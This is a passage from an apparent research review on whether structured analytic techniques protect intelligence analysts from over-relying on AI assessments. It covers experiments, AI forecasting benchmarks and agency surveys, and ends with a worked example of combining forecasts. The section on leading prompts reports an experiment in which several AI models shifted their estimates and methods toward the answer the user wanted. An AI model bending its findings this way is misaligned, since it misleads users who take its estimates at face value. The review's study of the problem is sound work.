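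The AI was also wrong far more often than an agency would tolerate. Its error rate was about 25 per cent in the meal experiment and 50 per cent in the logic and house-price experiments. Such high error rates make any procedure that encourages doubt look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system.

Nobody has shown that the benefits last. Participants spent an average of 15 minutes on the meal experiment and about an hour on the review of AI plans, and neither study retested its participants later. Analysts would repeat a procedure for years, and might get better at it or learn to get through it without thinking.

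The experiments are a limited guide to how much time and effort these procedures would take in intelligence work. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Checking many AI assessments takes no less effort, because an analyst can do it properly only by weighing the reports herself. People can form an opinion about a plate of food in thirty seconds, but an analyst may need days to form one about an adversary's plans. If an agency makes analysts record a serious judgement before they see the AI's draft, it loses much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

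## Tests of AI models that apply structured techniques themselves

Structured techniques take analysts a lot of time. An AI model can rate sixty reports against five hypotheses in minutes, so some practitioners propose having the model apply the techniques itself.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argues that testing competing hypotheses has become more important and more achievable, because AI tools can now do at scale what used to take a lot of labour. It calls on agencies to agree standards for these tools and to record the data, prompts and model behind each result. It also warns that tradecraft can become "performative", and a tool that produces a finished matrix on request could easily make that worse.

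*Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that a practitioner built as a weekend project to apply structured techniques. One agent interviewed the customer, others planned the search and collected material, and a coordinator chose which techniques to use. Separate agents then generated scenarios, tried to refute them, weighed the evidence and checked assumptions. The collecting agent never saw the intelligence question, so that it could not favour material that suited an answer. Dimyanoglu concluded that the system did not work. A weekend project is weak evidence of what a well-funded agency could build, but nobody seems to have published an account of a system that worked.

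### When the model that wrote the draft also checks it

Suppose an AI model drafts an assessment that an attack will come from the north, and the analyst asks the same model to test it with analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). If the model misread a cable the first time, it will probably misread it again when it rates that cable in the matrix. If it left out a hypothesis, the matrix will have no column for that hypothesis. The analyst ends up with the same error, supported by dozens of ratings with a reason for each.

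How much she should trust the check depends on how often it agrees with wrong drafts. Suppose the system's drafts are right 80 per cent of the time, and the matrix agrees with 95 per cent of the right drafts and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 95/90, which should raise her confidence in a draft only from 80 to 81 per cent.

If a colleague works through the reports separately and agrees with 90 per cent of correct drafts but only 30 per cent of wrong ones, her agreement should raise the analyst's confidence to 92 per cent, and her disagreement should lower it to 36 per cent. An analyst who mistakes the model's matrix for this kind of independent second opinion counts the model's judgement twice.

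A different model might be a closer substitute for a colleague, but two models trained on similar text may share many errors. Researchers have not yet measured how often a matrix reveals mistakes made by the model that filled it in.

### HypoArena

The largest test of AI models with these techniques, HypoArena, measures how well they propose hypotheses. *Before the Action* introduced the test, which has 988 cases, in July 2026. The researchers took finished documents, such as accident investigations, reports on computer failures and scientific papers, and used an AI model to reconstruct the facts without the conclusions. Fifteen models then had to suggest explanations or predictions worth investigating.

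Each model worked through the cases twice, first answering directly and then with a choice of 12 techniques adapted from Heuer and Pherson's handbook, including ACH, an assumptions check, devil's advocacy and a premortem. It could pass the results of one technique on to the next. The adapted version of ACH kept the usual scoring rule.

Another AI model, Seed 2.0 Pro, judged two sets of hypotheses at a time, in both orders, on qualities such as how well the evidence supported them and how many distinct possibilities they covered. The researchers turned its verdicts into chess-style ratings that start at 1,500. The table, calculated from the published ratings, shows how each model's rating changed when it could use the techniques. The scientific cases come from biomedicine, machine learning and social science, and the analytical ones from company finances, computer failures and accidents.

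| Model | All cases | Scientific cases | Analytical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +33 | +144 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +26 | +10 | +42 |
| GLM-5.1 | +19 | −34 | +72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +9 | −12 | +29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 | +4 | +11 |
| GLM-5 | +7 | −7 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6 | −11 | +24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6 | −12 | +24 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | +3 | −31 | +36 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | −0.4 | −18 | +18 |
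| MiniMax M2.5 | −5 | −40 | +29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −28 | −35 | −21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −39 | −69 | −10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −44 | −54 | −34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | −101 | −15 |

Nine models improved and six got worse, and the average change was almost zero. Strong models were no more likely to improve than weak ones. Several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

The overall average combines opposite results for the two kinds of case. On the analytical cases, 11 of the 15 models improved, and the average across all 15 rose by 25 points. On the scientific cases, 12 got worse, and the average fell by 25 points. This is probably because the scientific cases asked for a single hypothesis, while the analytical ones allowed any number. Techniques that generate alternatives are more useful when the answer can include them. The researchers also noticed that some models used the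 techniques to work out several good possibilities but left most of them out of the final answer.

This is mildly encouraging, because intelligence questions look more like the analytical cases. But the benefit is small, since a 25-point gain means winning about 54 comparisons in 100 instead of 50 if the ratings follow the chess scale, as the published win rates suggest. The models also chose their own techniques, so we can't tell from the results what ACH contributed.

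The judge also did not score whether hypotheses were true. Its rankings closely matched those of human experts overall (a correlation of 0.98), but less closely in biomedicine (0.67). A second AI judge agreed with it on only about two-thirds of individual comparisons. These checks appear to cover only the answers that models wrote without the techniques. HypoArena therefore offers some evidence that the techniques help a model suggest more possibilities to an analyst, but no evidence about whether they help it detect errors in its own assessments.

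### When the prompt hints at the wanted answer

An analyst who asks an AI system to argue against its own draft is telling it what result she wants. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested how such hints affect a model's analysis. It used invented price data covering five years at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The mergers gradually raised prices by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and had no effect in three others, so the average rise by the end was about 4.2 per cent.

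Fourteen models analysed the same data to answer the same question, but the request was worded in three ways. In the neutral version, the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they do not. Most models did the task 30 times with each request, and the researchers repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops.

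The models that came closest to the truth under the neutral request often changed their estimates most when the user wanted a particular result. When the user wanted to show no rise, the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply towards zero. The better models generally gave higher estimates when asked to show a rise. Some models also changed their statistical methods.

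Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can find more ways to analyse the data also has more ways to reach the answer the user seems to want. With only 14 models, the pattern could have other causes, and newer models may behave differently. One could also object that "I want to show" is an instruction to make a case, which the models followed. The researchers reply that a model can present its findings sympathetically without changing the estimate. They are right that a user who takes the estimate at face value is in danger, whatever the model's reason for shifting it.

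For an analyst, the result means that a good counter-argument from an AI system is weak evidence against the system's own draft. Suppose the system puts the chance of a northern attack at 75 per cent when she asks neutrally, 90 per cent when she asks it to show that the attack will come from the north, and 35 per cent when she asks it to show the opposite. The reports are the same each time, so the 55-point spread comes from the request. She may still learn something from the third answer if it cites a cable she had overlooked, because she can read the cable and judge it herself. The 35 per cent figure is only weak evidence about where the attack will come. People finding an AI devil's advocate helpful doesn't show that its case is sound.

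Allen and Peterson recommend running an analysis with confirming, disconfirming and neutral requests and treating a large change in the answer as a warning. This takes very little effort with an AI system, whereas few human analysts could approach the same reports afresh three times. But a stable answer may still be wrong, because a model that treats a forged cable as genuine could make the same mistake each time.

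The experiment also suggests that the draft could distort a later check. If the analyst pastes the draft into her request, or continues the conversation in which the model wrote it, the model may treat the draft as evidence of the answer she wants. The hospital experiment did not test this.

### A matrix the analyst can edit

Alternatively, the AI can sort the material while the analyst controls the argument. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe software that extracts claims, evidence and assumptions from a set of documents and links each one to the passage it came from. It uses Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which people found hard to draw by hand.

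The software compares rival claims in a matrix modelled on ACH. A language model rates each item of evidence as supporting a claim, counting against it or neutral, and the items that best distinguish between the claims appear first. The analyst can overrule a rating, or exclude an item to see whether the conclusion still holds. The model can also propose new evidence or objections, which enter the argument only if the analyst accepts them. If she changes something an earlier AI summary relied on, the software marks the summary as out of date.

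The developers show how this might work on the intelligence question of whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. They gave the software five public reports and two opposite answers. Most of the evidence, such as America's dependence on China and its limited capacity to refine the metals, described the present problem and fitted both answers. The reports could not settle the question, which depended on how fast new factories could grow. That finding was useful because a fluent AI summary might well have chosen one of the answers anyway.

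The software can also expose unstated assumptions. In a medical example, the case for a cancer drug depended on results in mice carrying over to patients. No source stated this, so the software marked it as inferred. An intelligence analyst would want the same mark beside an unsourced assumption such as "tanks can only use the northern road".

GroundWork does not remove the risk that one model repeats its own error. The model helps select the evidence and rates it, and the matrix leaves out items the model rates neutral. If the model wrongly rates a decisive cable neutral, the analyst may never see it in the matrix. She can correct a bad rating only if she notices it, and a neat layout may make her less likely to check. Vink and colleagues caution that a coherent argument is something to examine and does not prove that the reasoning is sound.

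They showed the software to four professionals from their own networks: a data analyst in consulting, a start-up executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. Each session lasted about an hour and consisted of an interview and a guided demonstration. Such sessions can show whether people recognise the structure from their own work and what they find missing from it. Nobody from an intelligence agency took part, and nobody compared the participants' work with and without the software, so it remains untested whether the software makes judgements more accurate or reduces deference.

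All four recognised it, but knowing that a source supports a claim did not tell them how much weight the source deserved. The lawyer gave a supreme court ruling more weight than any number of lower court rulings, and the immunologist discounted papers that had not passed peer review. An intelligence analyst would similarly want to know whether a report came from a proven source or a new one, which a cell marked "supports" doesn't show.

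The consultant worried about losing control of the process, because sorting documents was also a way of learning what they meant. This is a serious concern if the analyst is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, since letting the software arrange the evidence may save her hours but leave her knowing the reports too poorly to spot errors. The executive wanted AI to do "a lot of remembering, but not a lot of thinking", but rating evidence involves some of both.

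### How accurate AI forecasts are in late 2026

How often analysts err by deferring to an AI depends on how often the AI is right. There is no public record of AI accuracy on classified questions, but tournaments on public events now show fairly clearly how accurate AI is.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. In spring 2026 the questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems and combine the ten best systems into a team. The table gives the professionals' average lead over that team, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

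| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest lead is so small that it could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still did well. Four of the ten beat every individual AI system in the summer tournament, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

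An analyst with one AI coworker is closer to using a single system than a team of ten systems. In the spring, the best system alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten systems trailed by about 2. That difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with different systems making partly different mistakes. Adding weaker systems made the results worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points.

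A second benchmark, ForecastBench, has produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so models that keep improving are being compared with old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The objection does not apply to Metaculus, whose professional forecasters make their predictions at the same time as the AI systems.

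A different problem is that forecasters see the current market price on ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had demonstrably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters. A system could therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the market price, but analysts' questions rarely come with one.

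In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the public results support his view. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. The systems that do so are mostly specialised, and he estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

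So on a public question that will have a clear answer within months, an analyst who adopts a leading AI system's forecast will usually be at least as accurate as if she had relied on her own, unless she is an exceptional forecaster. A procedure that made her overrule such forecasts more often would probably make her less accurate.

Many intelligence questions instead concern, for example, a fact that an adversary is hiding now or what would happen if a government took a certain step. Alexander lists the second kind, conditional forecasts, among the remaining challenges. AI systems in the tournaments also have no secret reports to misread and face few adversaries with a reason to deceive them.

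Even when an analyst and an AI system are equally accurate, she can do better by averaging their forecasts than by deferring to the system or ignoring it. If the two forecasts have the same average squared error and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of the forecasts has (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90 per cent, of that error. If she copies the system's forecast, the correlation is 1 and averaging does not reduce the error.

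## Surveys, document reviews and accounts from agencies

A procedure can protect an analyst from a wrong AI assessment only if she uses it and it can change her mind. Some people who know the techniques well worry that analysts apply them only as a formality. Artner and colleagues warn that the techniques are unlikely to help if they become "box-checking exercises", and The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* raises the same concern.

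### What would count as ritual

A technique is a ritual if the analyst fills in the form after settling on her judgement, or if she would have reached the same judgement without filling it in.

An agency could check the second condition by comparing when the analyst completed the matrix with when she wrote her key judgements. This check works less well when an AI system can fill in a matrix in minutes, because the matrix might then come first, as the rules require, even though the analyst took no part in it.

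The first condition is harder to check, because nobody can know what the analyst would have concluded without the form. One unchanged judgement proves little. A blood test that confirms a doctor's diagnosis was still worth doing if it could have come back different. But if a procedure hardly ever changes analysts' judgements, or their confidence in them, across hundreds of assessments, some of them wrong, it is fair to call the procedure a ritual.

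Surveys show that many analysts don't complete the form at all. But surveys and reviews of finished reports can't settle whether structured techniques protect analysts from deferring to AI, because they don't show what analysts thought beforehand. The experiments provide limited evidence. In the British trial, for example, more than a third of the analysts trained in ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

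### How often analysts use the techniques

Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency and interviewed 15 of them afterwards. One in three said they never used structured techniques. Analysts with training in analysis were more likely to use them, with an association of 0.41 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect) (Cramér's V). Analysts who believed the techniques were valuable were also more likely to use them, but this association was weaker, at 0.23, and only just statistically significant. Time pressure had no significant relationship with use.

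The result on time pressure is surprising because almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed for their 2016 review said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for reports with short deadlines. Both findings could be true, since an analyst with a free week may also decide that a matrix takes more time than it is worth, and a survey of 80 people could easily miss a weak effect. Advocates reply that work done early in a project saves time later, when colleagues edit the report and other offices have to agree to it.

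If training causes analysts to use the techniques, an agency can increase use by running more courses. Coulthart's survey can't show that training has this effect, because analysts who like the techniques may seek out the training, and offices that rely on them may send their staff. At INTCEN, the European Union's intelligence analysis centre, most analysts have had some training in the techniques, but a study that drew on questionnaires from 11 of them found that analysts there seldom used them. The head of the centre's analysis division thought the techniques required analysts with experience of using them and projects that go beyond current events.

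A later survey covered a fusion centre, an American office where federal, state and local agencies pool information about threats. Coulthart, one of its authors, said he found that most analysts think the techniques are useful, "just not for them". The sample was small, but this attitude would be a serious obstacle to any procedure against deference, because analysts who believe that only their colleagues trust AI too readily have no reason to check whether they do too.

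Dhami and Careless surveyed 113 analysts about their working methods. Trainers and managers had already labelled each method as careful or intuitive, but the analysts were not told the labels. Careful methods were more common than intuitive ones when analysts worked out what a customer wanted, processed data and communicated conclusions, but not when they planned their work, obtained data and interpreted the results. An AI assessment competes most directly with the analyst's own judgement during interpretation, so a structured technique could add the most at that stage.

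The analysts' answers had little to do with their training, experience or level of skill. Together with Coulthart's result, this could mean that training leads analysts to use a named technique without making the rest of their work more careful. But the two surveys had different respondents and questions, so this is only a possibility.

Dhami and Careless (2021) also note in *Intelligence Analysis Support Guide* that in earlier research, analysts did not routinely follow a logical order of work. The experiment with the flexible TRACE software suggested that this is not necessarily a fault. But an analyst who works through the eight steps of ACH in any order she likes may well begin with the conclusion.

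Low use limits what any procedure can achieve. Suppose a procedure halves the number of wrong AI assessments that its users accept, but one analyst in three never uses it. If users and non-users accepted the same number per analyst to begin with, the agency's total falls by only a third. It falls by less if the analysts who skip the procedure also defer the most.

### What finished reports contain

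Artner and colleagues also looked for signs of structured techniques in 63 finished reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Intelligence Council (NIC), whose assessments draw on all the American agencies.

| Sample | Reports | With a visible technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| NIC products posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
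| DIA and CIA reports on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 63 | 18 |

Ten of the 18 used alternative scenarios, which describe several ways the future might unfold. Others used lists of warning signs, an assumptions check or a "what if" exercise. None visibly used ACH, the technique that researchers have tested most. Some authors may have used it early on without mentioning it, but Artner and colleagues thought unreported use of techniques unlikely in most of the CIA reports, because almost all of them had notes describing their authors' research methods. The sample is small and old, and Artner and colleagues did not mean it to represent the agencies' work in general.

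Artner and colleagues cite two experiments that Philip Tetlock published in 2005, in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. The unpacking effect is a likely reason, since people assign some probability to each vivid future and the total grows. Heuer and Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. That is a reasonable defence of putting scenarios in reports, but it gives no reason to think that they would help an analyst decide whether an AI forecast is right.

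The reports that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes. Those without them mostly gave a single forecast in which present trends continued, and many left the assumptions behind it unexamined. The best exception was a CIA report that weighed the evidence for and against four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. It also covered what would follow if an assumption were wrong, whether it had once been true but no longer was, and where analysts disagreed. Such a report is hard to produce by applying a technique only as a formality.

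But the general finding is partly circular, because a report built around three futures is bound to cover more than one. The reviewers also knew which reports used a technique when they judged the reports' quality, and offices may choose techniques for subjects that are already obviously uncertain. The review did not examine whether the judgements were accurate, and it could not show whether a technique had changed anyone's mind. One CIA report presented the cases of two opposing teams without explaining whether the analysts really disagreed or were only playing parts, which matters because experiments suggest that real dissent works better than role-play.

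### The case for a written trail

A matrix can provide the transparency that Gustafson and other defenders value even if the analyst fills it in as a ritual, after making up her mind. A reviewer may still notice that her conclusion rests on a single source.

The RAND review gives this defence some support. Reports that used techniques were generally better at separating assumptions from judgements and at setting out a logical argument. But using a technique evidently doesn't make the reasoning visible unless the author also writes it down. Most of the scenario reports in the 2013 sample did not explain where their scenarios came from, so a reader couldn't tell whether they were based on a structured exercise or one expert's intuition. Another report named two factors as decisive without giving a reason for choosing them.

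Artner and colleagues doubted that senior officials would have the time or inclination to retrace the logic behind several opposing outcomes. They expected other analysts and working-level officials to benefit more, and suggested a separate line of internal reports for them. They also listed as an open question whether the people who read intelligence think the techniques improve it.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed usually "do not travel with the document" that readers receive. It proposes that AI tools record each step of the work in a searchable log.

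A log could be better than an ACH matrix for detecting deference. It could show when the analyst first opened the AI draft, which of the underlying reports she read, and what she changed afterwards, none of which the matrix has a place for. However, a log that records mainly what the AI system did would reveal little about the analyst's reasoning, and its length might make reviewers think she was more careful than she was.

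Quality reviews can also encourage analysts to use structured techniques for show. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, lists meeting tradecraft standards as one of three methods that intelligence agencies have used to judge their analysis. Analysts who know this have a reason to make their reports look rigorous. In 2014, though, the American agencies' regular quality reviews did not specifically examine whether analysts had used structured techniques, so the pressure to fill in a matrix for show may have been weaker than critics suppose. The low rate of visible use of these techniques also suggests this.

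### What intelligence professionals argued in 2026

In 2026 the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published several essays on how digital tools affect analysts' thinking. They are informed arguments by people close to the work, and they express the writers' own views, not those of the agencies.

Debora Pfaff, who teaches research at the National Intelligence University, argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data to think about, while generative AI becomes part of their thinking. She says it influences how analysts frame a question and which options they consider each time they return to the question. If Pfaff is right, a procedure that starts when analysts receive a finished AI assessment may start too late.

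She describes several ways this could go wrong. AI assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Busy analysts may accept AI text uncritically and end up judging the machine's reasoning instead of doing their own. Junior analysts may have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to form judgements. AI tools may also push everyone towards the most common interpretation, which would remove the real disagreement that makes groups think harder.

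Pfaff makes five recommendations:

- Mark which parts of a product came from AI, and describe the prompts.
- Emphasise or enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques.
- Use several AI models alongside human judgement, so that they don't all converge on one answer.
- Teach analysts about the limits of AI.
- Keep logs, and review cases in which AI judgements led to mistakes.

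Recording the prompts is useful because a reviewer who sees only the answer can't tell whether the request hinted at what the user wanted to hear. In the hospital-merger experiment, such hints changed the models' estimates. Marking the AI's contribution will be harder. An analyst can label a paragraph she pasted in, but she may not know how much an AI draft she read earlier influenced a paragraph she wrote herself.

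The second recommendation has the weakest support. Pfaff expects structured techniques to keep human thinking at the centre of analysis, but she cites no experiment in which they did so, and the trials of ACH give little reason to expect that they would. She also maintains that AI cannot think, partly because language models answer no when asked whether they can create new knowledge. Such answers are poor evidence of a model's abilities, and her claim is hard to reconcile with AI forecasts that nearly match those of professionals. Her worries don't depend on this claim, because an analyst can also defer too much to a system that reasons well.

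Martin's account of intelligence as delegation helps explain why labelling matters. Policymakers who can't do the sense-making themselves can't easily know whether the analyst weighed the evidence or accepted an AI system's answer, so they have to rely on the intelligence service to tell them.

Edmondson argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to take in, and that this makes restraint, such as reporting that the evidence is too thin for a judgement, harder to sustain even if nobody intends harm. The film-question experiments offer some support, since people who could consult an AI almost stopped declining to answer. A structured technique could add to the problem, because a completed matrix is easy to take in and a hurried manager can see that it exists much faster than she can find out whether anyone thought about it.

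### Training analysts to question AI

*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) makes a fuller case for AI training. Its central claim is that analysts don't need to know how to build or operate AI tools but must be able to answer three sets of questions about them. What kind of question can the tool address, and is that the kind the decision-maker needs answered? What data did its developers train it on, and how closely do those data resemble the present case? Does the output represent a description, an estimate, a classification or a causal relationship?

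These questions work well for a specialised tool. If developers trained image-recognition software on pictures of vehicles in the desert, an analyst has good reason to be careful with its labels for vehicles in snow. The questions are harder to answer for a general language model, which has learned from a very wide range of text, because an analyst can't easily tell whether that text resembles the situation on one border.

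The essay also separates AI-facilitated outputs, which speed up work that analysts could do themselves, from AI-generated outputs, which reveal patterns that analysts might never find. AI-generated outputs need more scrutiny because there is often no human result to compare them with. The distinction is sensible, but an AI assessment doesn't fit neatly into either category. An analyst could have predicted an attack from the north without AI, but she may find the system's prediction as hard to check as a pattern in a million phone records.

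It also addresses confirmation bias. People examine an output less critically when it matches their expectations, so analysts should question a reassuring answer in the same way as a surprising one, asking whether it could be due to chance, a flaw in the method, or deception. Heuer's instructions for ACH call for similar questions, and an analyst could ask them without drawing a matrix.

The argument draws on policy reports and academic articles, and no trial has shown that such a course reduces deference. The closest evidence, from the West Point cadets and the nine-country survey, is mixed. The puzzle and game-show experiments provide better support for training that lets analysts see how often a system is wrong.

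### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection in real operations

To show that someone wrongly deferred to an AI system, an investigator has to know what the system recommended, what the person knew at the time, what the person decided and what turned out to be true, and then judge whether the decision would have been different without the system. Armed forces and intelligence agencies seldom release all this information. Public cases are a poor guide to how common such errors are, because nobody has a reason to investigate when an officer correctly accepts or rejects a recommendation.

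Recent accounts of AI in targeting are mostly about speed. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to identify targets. Before 2026, 20 people using it matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Officers working at that pace have less opportunity to form their own views. But figures on speed don't show how many recommendations were wrong, how many of those the officers accepted, or how many sound ones they rejected. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether deference made the system's errors worse or officers caught most of them.

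The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that helped generate lists of suspected combatants in Gaza, shows how hard it is to identify deference from outside. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to approve a strike, which would make errors very likely. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had decided to accept.

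The remedy depends on why operators approve wrong identifications. If they approve whatever appears on the screen, a procedure that makes them stop and think might prevent some errors. If commanders have decided to act on identifications that are, say, 90 per cent likely to be right, about one in ten will be wrong unless the operators have information that the system lacks. A structured technique would not change that threshold, which only the commanders could raise.

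In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error when they shot down an airliner that their combat system had correctly identified. The US military's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing along a commercial route, while crew members reported it was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew expected an attack from the air. They seem to have interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation, which is the bias Heuer designed ACH to counter.

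The crew would have done well to ask Heuer's question about what one should be seeing if another hypothesis were true. An airliner that had just taken off should be gaining height, and this one was. But it was in the air for only about seven minutes, so the crew had no time to fill in a matrix. A general warning to distrust the machine would have made the mistake more likely.

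## An adapted procedure and how to test it

The trials give little reason to have analysts use ACH to check AI assessments, but parts of other procedures have done better. An agency could combine those parts into a seven-step procedure, though nobody has tested all seven steps together. In the table, "tested" means that researchers have measured a step's effect on judgements involving an AI's answer, though never among working intelligence analysts.

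| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record a probability before seeing the AI's | Tested | Radiologists who did so agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong |
| 2. List the reports the AI used, and never enter its conclusion as separate evidence | Indirectly supported | The rules of probability; ACH users counted overlapping clues twice |
| 3. Grade the AI by its record on similar questions | Tested | Knowing a bad AI's score stopped people losing accuracy to it |
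| 4. Get a contrary case from a colleague or a different model | Tested with an AI advocate, indirectly supported for a colleague | An AI advocate showed some promise in groups; sincere dissent beat role-play |
| 5. Rerun the AI without its key item | Untested | None |
| 6. Combine the judgements by a fixed rule | Tested | Calculations on judgements that people and AI systems made separately |
| 7. Score the outcome | Indirectly supported | Immediate feedback with payment made people more selective, but analysts' feedback comes late |

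### Two separate judgements

Suppose an army is about to attack from either the north or the south. An analyst reads forty reports and records a 40 per cent chance that the attack will come from the north, with her reasons. One report is an intercepted order that names a northern starting point, but she suspects the enemy planted it, because its general staged a false build-up three years ago. She opens the AI's draft only after recording her estimate and reasons. The draft gives a 90 per cent chance of an attack from the north.

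Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined language models' forecasts with forecasts from prediction markets, crowds and statistical models. When a language model saw the other forecast before making its own, the accuracy it could add fell by about half. This is a good reason to keep the analyst's judgement separate from the AI's. An analyst who reads the AI's draft first may also add less accuracy, though the experiment tested only language models.

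Next, she lists the reports behind the draft, reads the two she hadn't already read, and keeps her estimate at 40 per cent. She doesn't give the AI's conclusion its own row, because multiplying her odds of 2 to 3 by the AI's 9 to 1 would count the same reports twice and give 6 to 1, or 86 per cent.

### Grading the AI as a source

Intelligence staff in NATO countries grade reports with the Admiralty Code. A letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means that staff cannot yet judge the source or the information. An agency could grade an AI system the same way, basing the letter on its record on similar questions. A new system would start at F. The agency could not give the system's conclusion a 1 just because it agreed with reports the system had read, since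 those reports are not independent confirmation.

The code has weaknesses that would carry over to grading AI assessments. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people rate information with various grades, some of it twice. People's two ratings agreed best when the source's letter grade and the information's number grade were moderately consistent, and less well when the grades clashed or matched completely. Ratings of trustworthiness also depended more on the source's reliability than on the information's credibility. An AI system graded A might therefore make a poorly supported conclusion look trustworthy.

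A count of right and wrong answers is more informative than a letter, but it has to cover a fairly large number of questions. A system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 29 questions in a row correctly, so a run that long is fair evidence that the error rate is below 10 per cent. With one error in 20 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. These limits come from *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to design tests of people working with AI and recommends repeating the measurements whenever the model changes. Agencies would find that hard, because a supplier may replace a model before 29 intelligence questions have been resolved.

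The past questions also have to be similar to the current one. A good record of counting ships in a harbour is little evidence that a system can predict a general's intentions. In the fictional case, the system has been right on 16 of 20 questions about where attacks would come from, so the analyst takes it seriously but doesn't treat its 90 per cent figure as established.

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) proposes scoring AI systems from 0 to 3 on each of the nine American tradecraft standards, such as describing sources and considering alternatives. The scores could show whether an analyst will be able to check a system's work. They can't replace a record of how often the system's judgements came true, because even the accuracy standard, as the paper describes it, requires clearly stated probabilities and not such a record.

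### The contrary case and the missing intercept

A colleague who has read the reports but seen neither judgement thinks the attack will come from the south, and writes out why. She cites bridging equipment moving there. The analyst checks and finds that the equipment moved on its usual maintenance date, so the movement is weak evidence. If no colleague were free, a different AI model could write the case in a new conversation, without seeing the draft. The analyst would then check the reports it cited and ignore the percentage it gave.

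She asks the original system for a fresh assessment without the intercepted order, and its estimate for the north falls from 90 to 60 per cent. The system can give different answers to the same request, so she compares the average of several runs that include the order with the average of several that omit it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging independent runs greatly improved AI forecasts, though each run after the first handful added less.

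The fall shows that the AI's confidence depends heavily on the order, but it doesn't show that the order is fake. A small change could have meant that another report contained the same information, so she also has to remove any reports that repeat it. If the order is fake, even 60 per cent may be too high, because an enemy has little reason to fake an order that reveals its real route.

The rerun also shows that most of the disagreement is about the intercepted order, which the AI treats as genuine and the analyst doesn't. This is more useful to her than knowing only that the two estimates were 90 and 40, because she can ask the officers who intercepted the order whether it is genuine. In this case they can't tell, so she still has two judgements to combine.

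### Combining 40 and 90 per cent

To average log-odds, she first divides each probability by the probability of the opposite. For 40 per cent this gives 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and for 90 per cent it gives 0.9/0.1, or 9. The natural logarithms of these odds are −0.41 and 2.20, and their average is 0.90. Converting back gives odds of 2.45, and

2.45/(1 + 2.45) ≈ 71 per cent.

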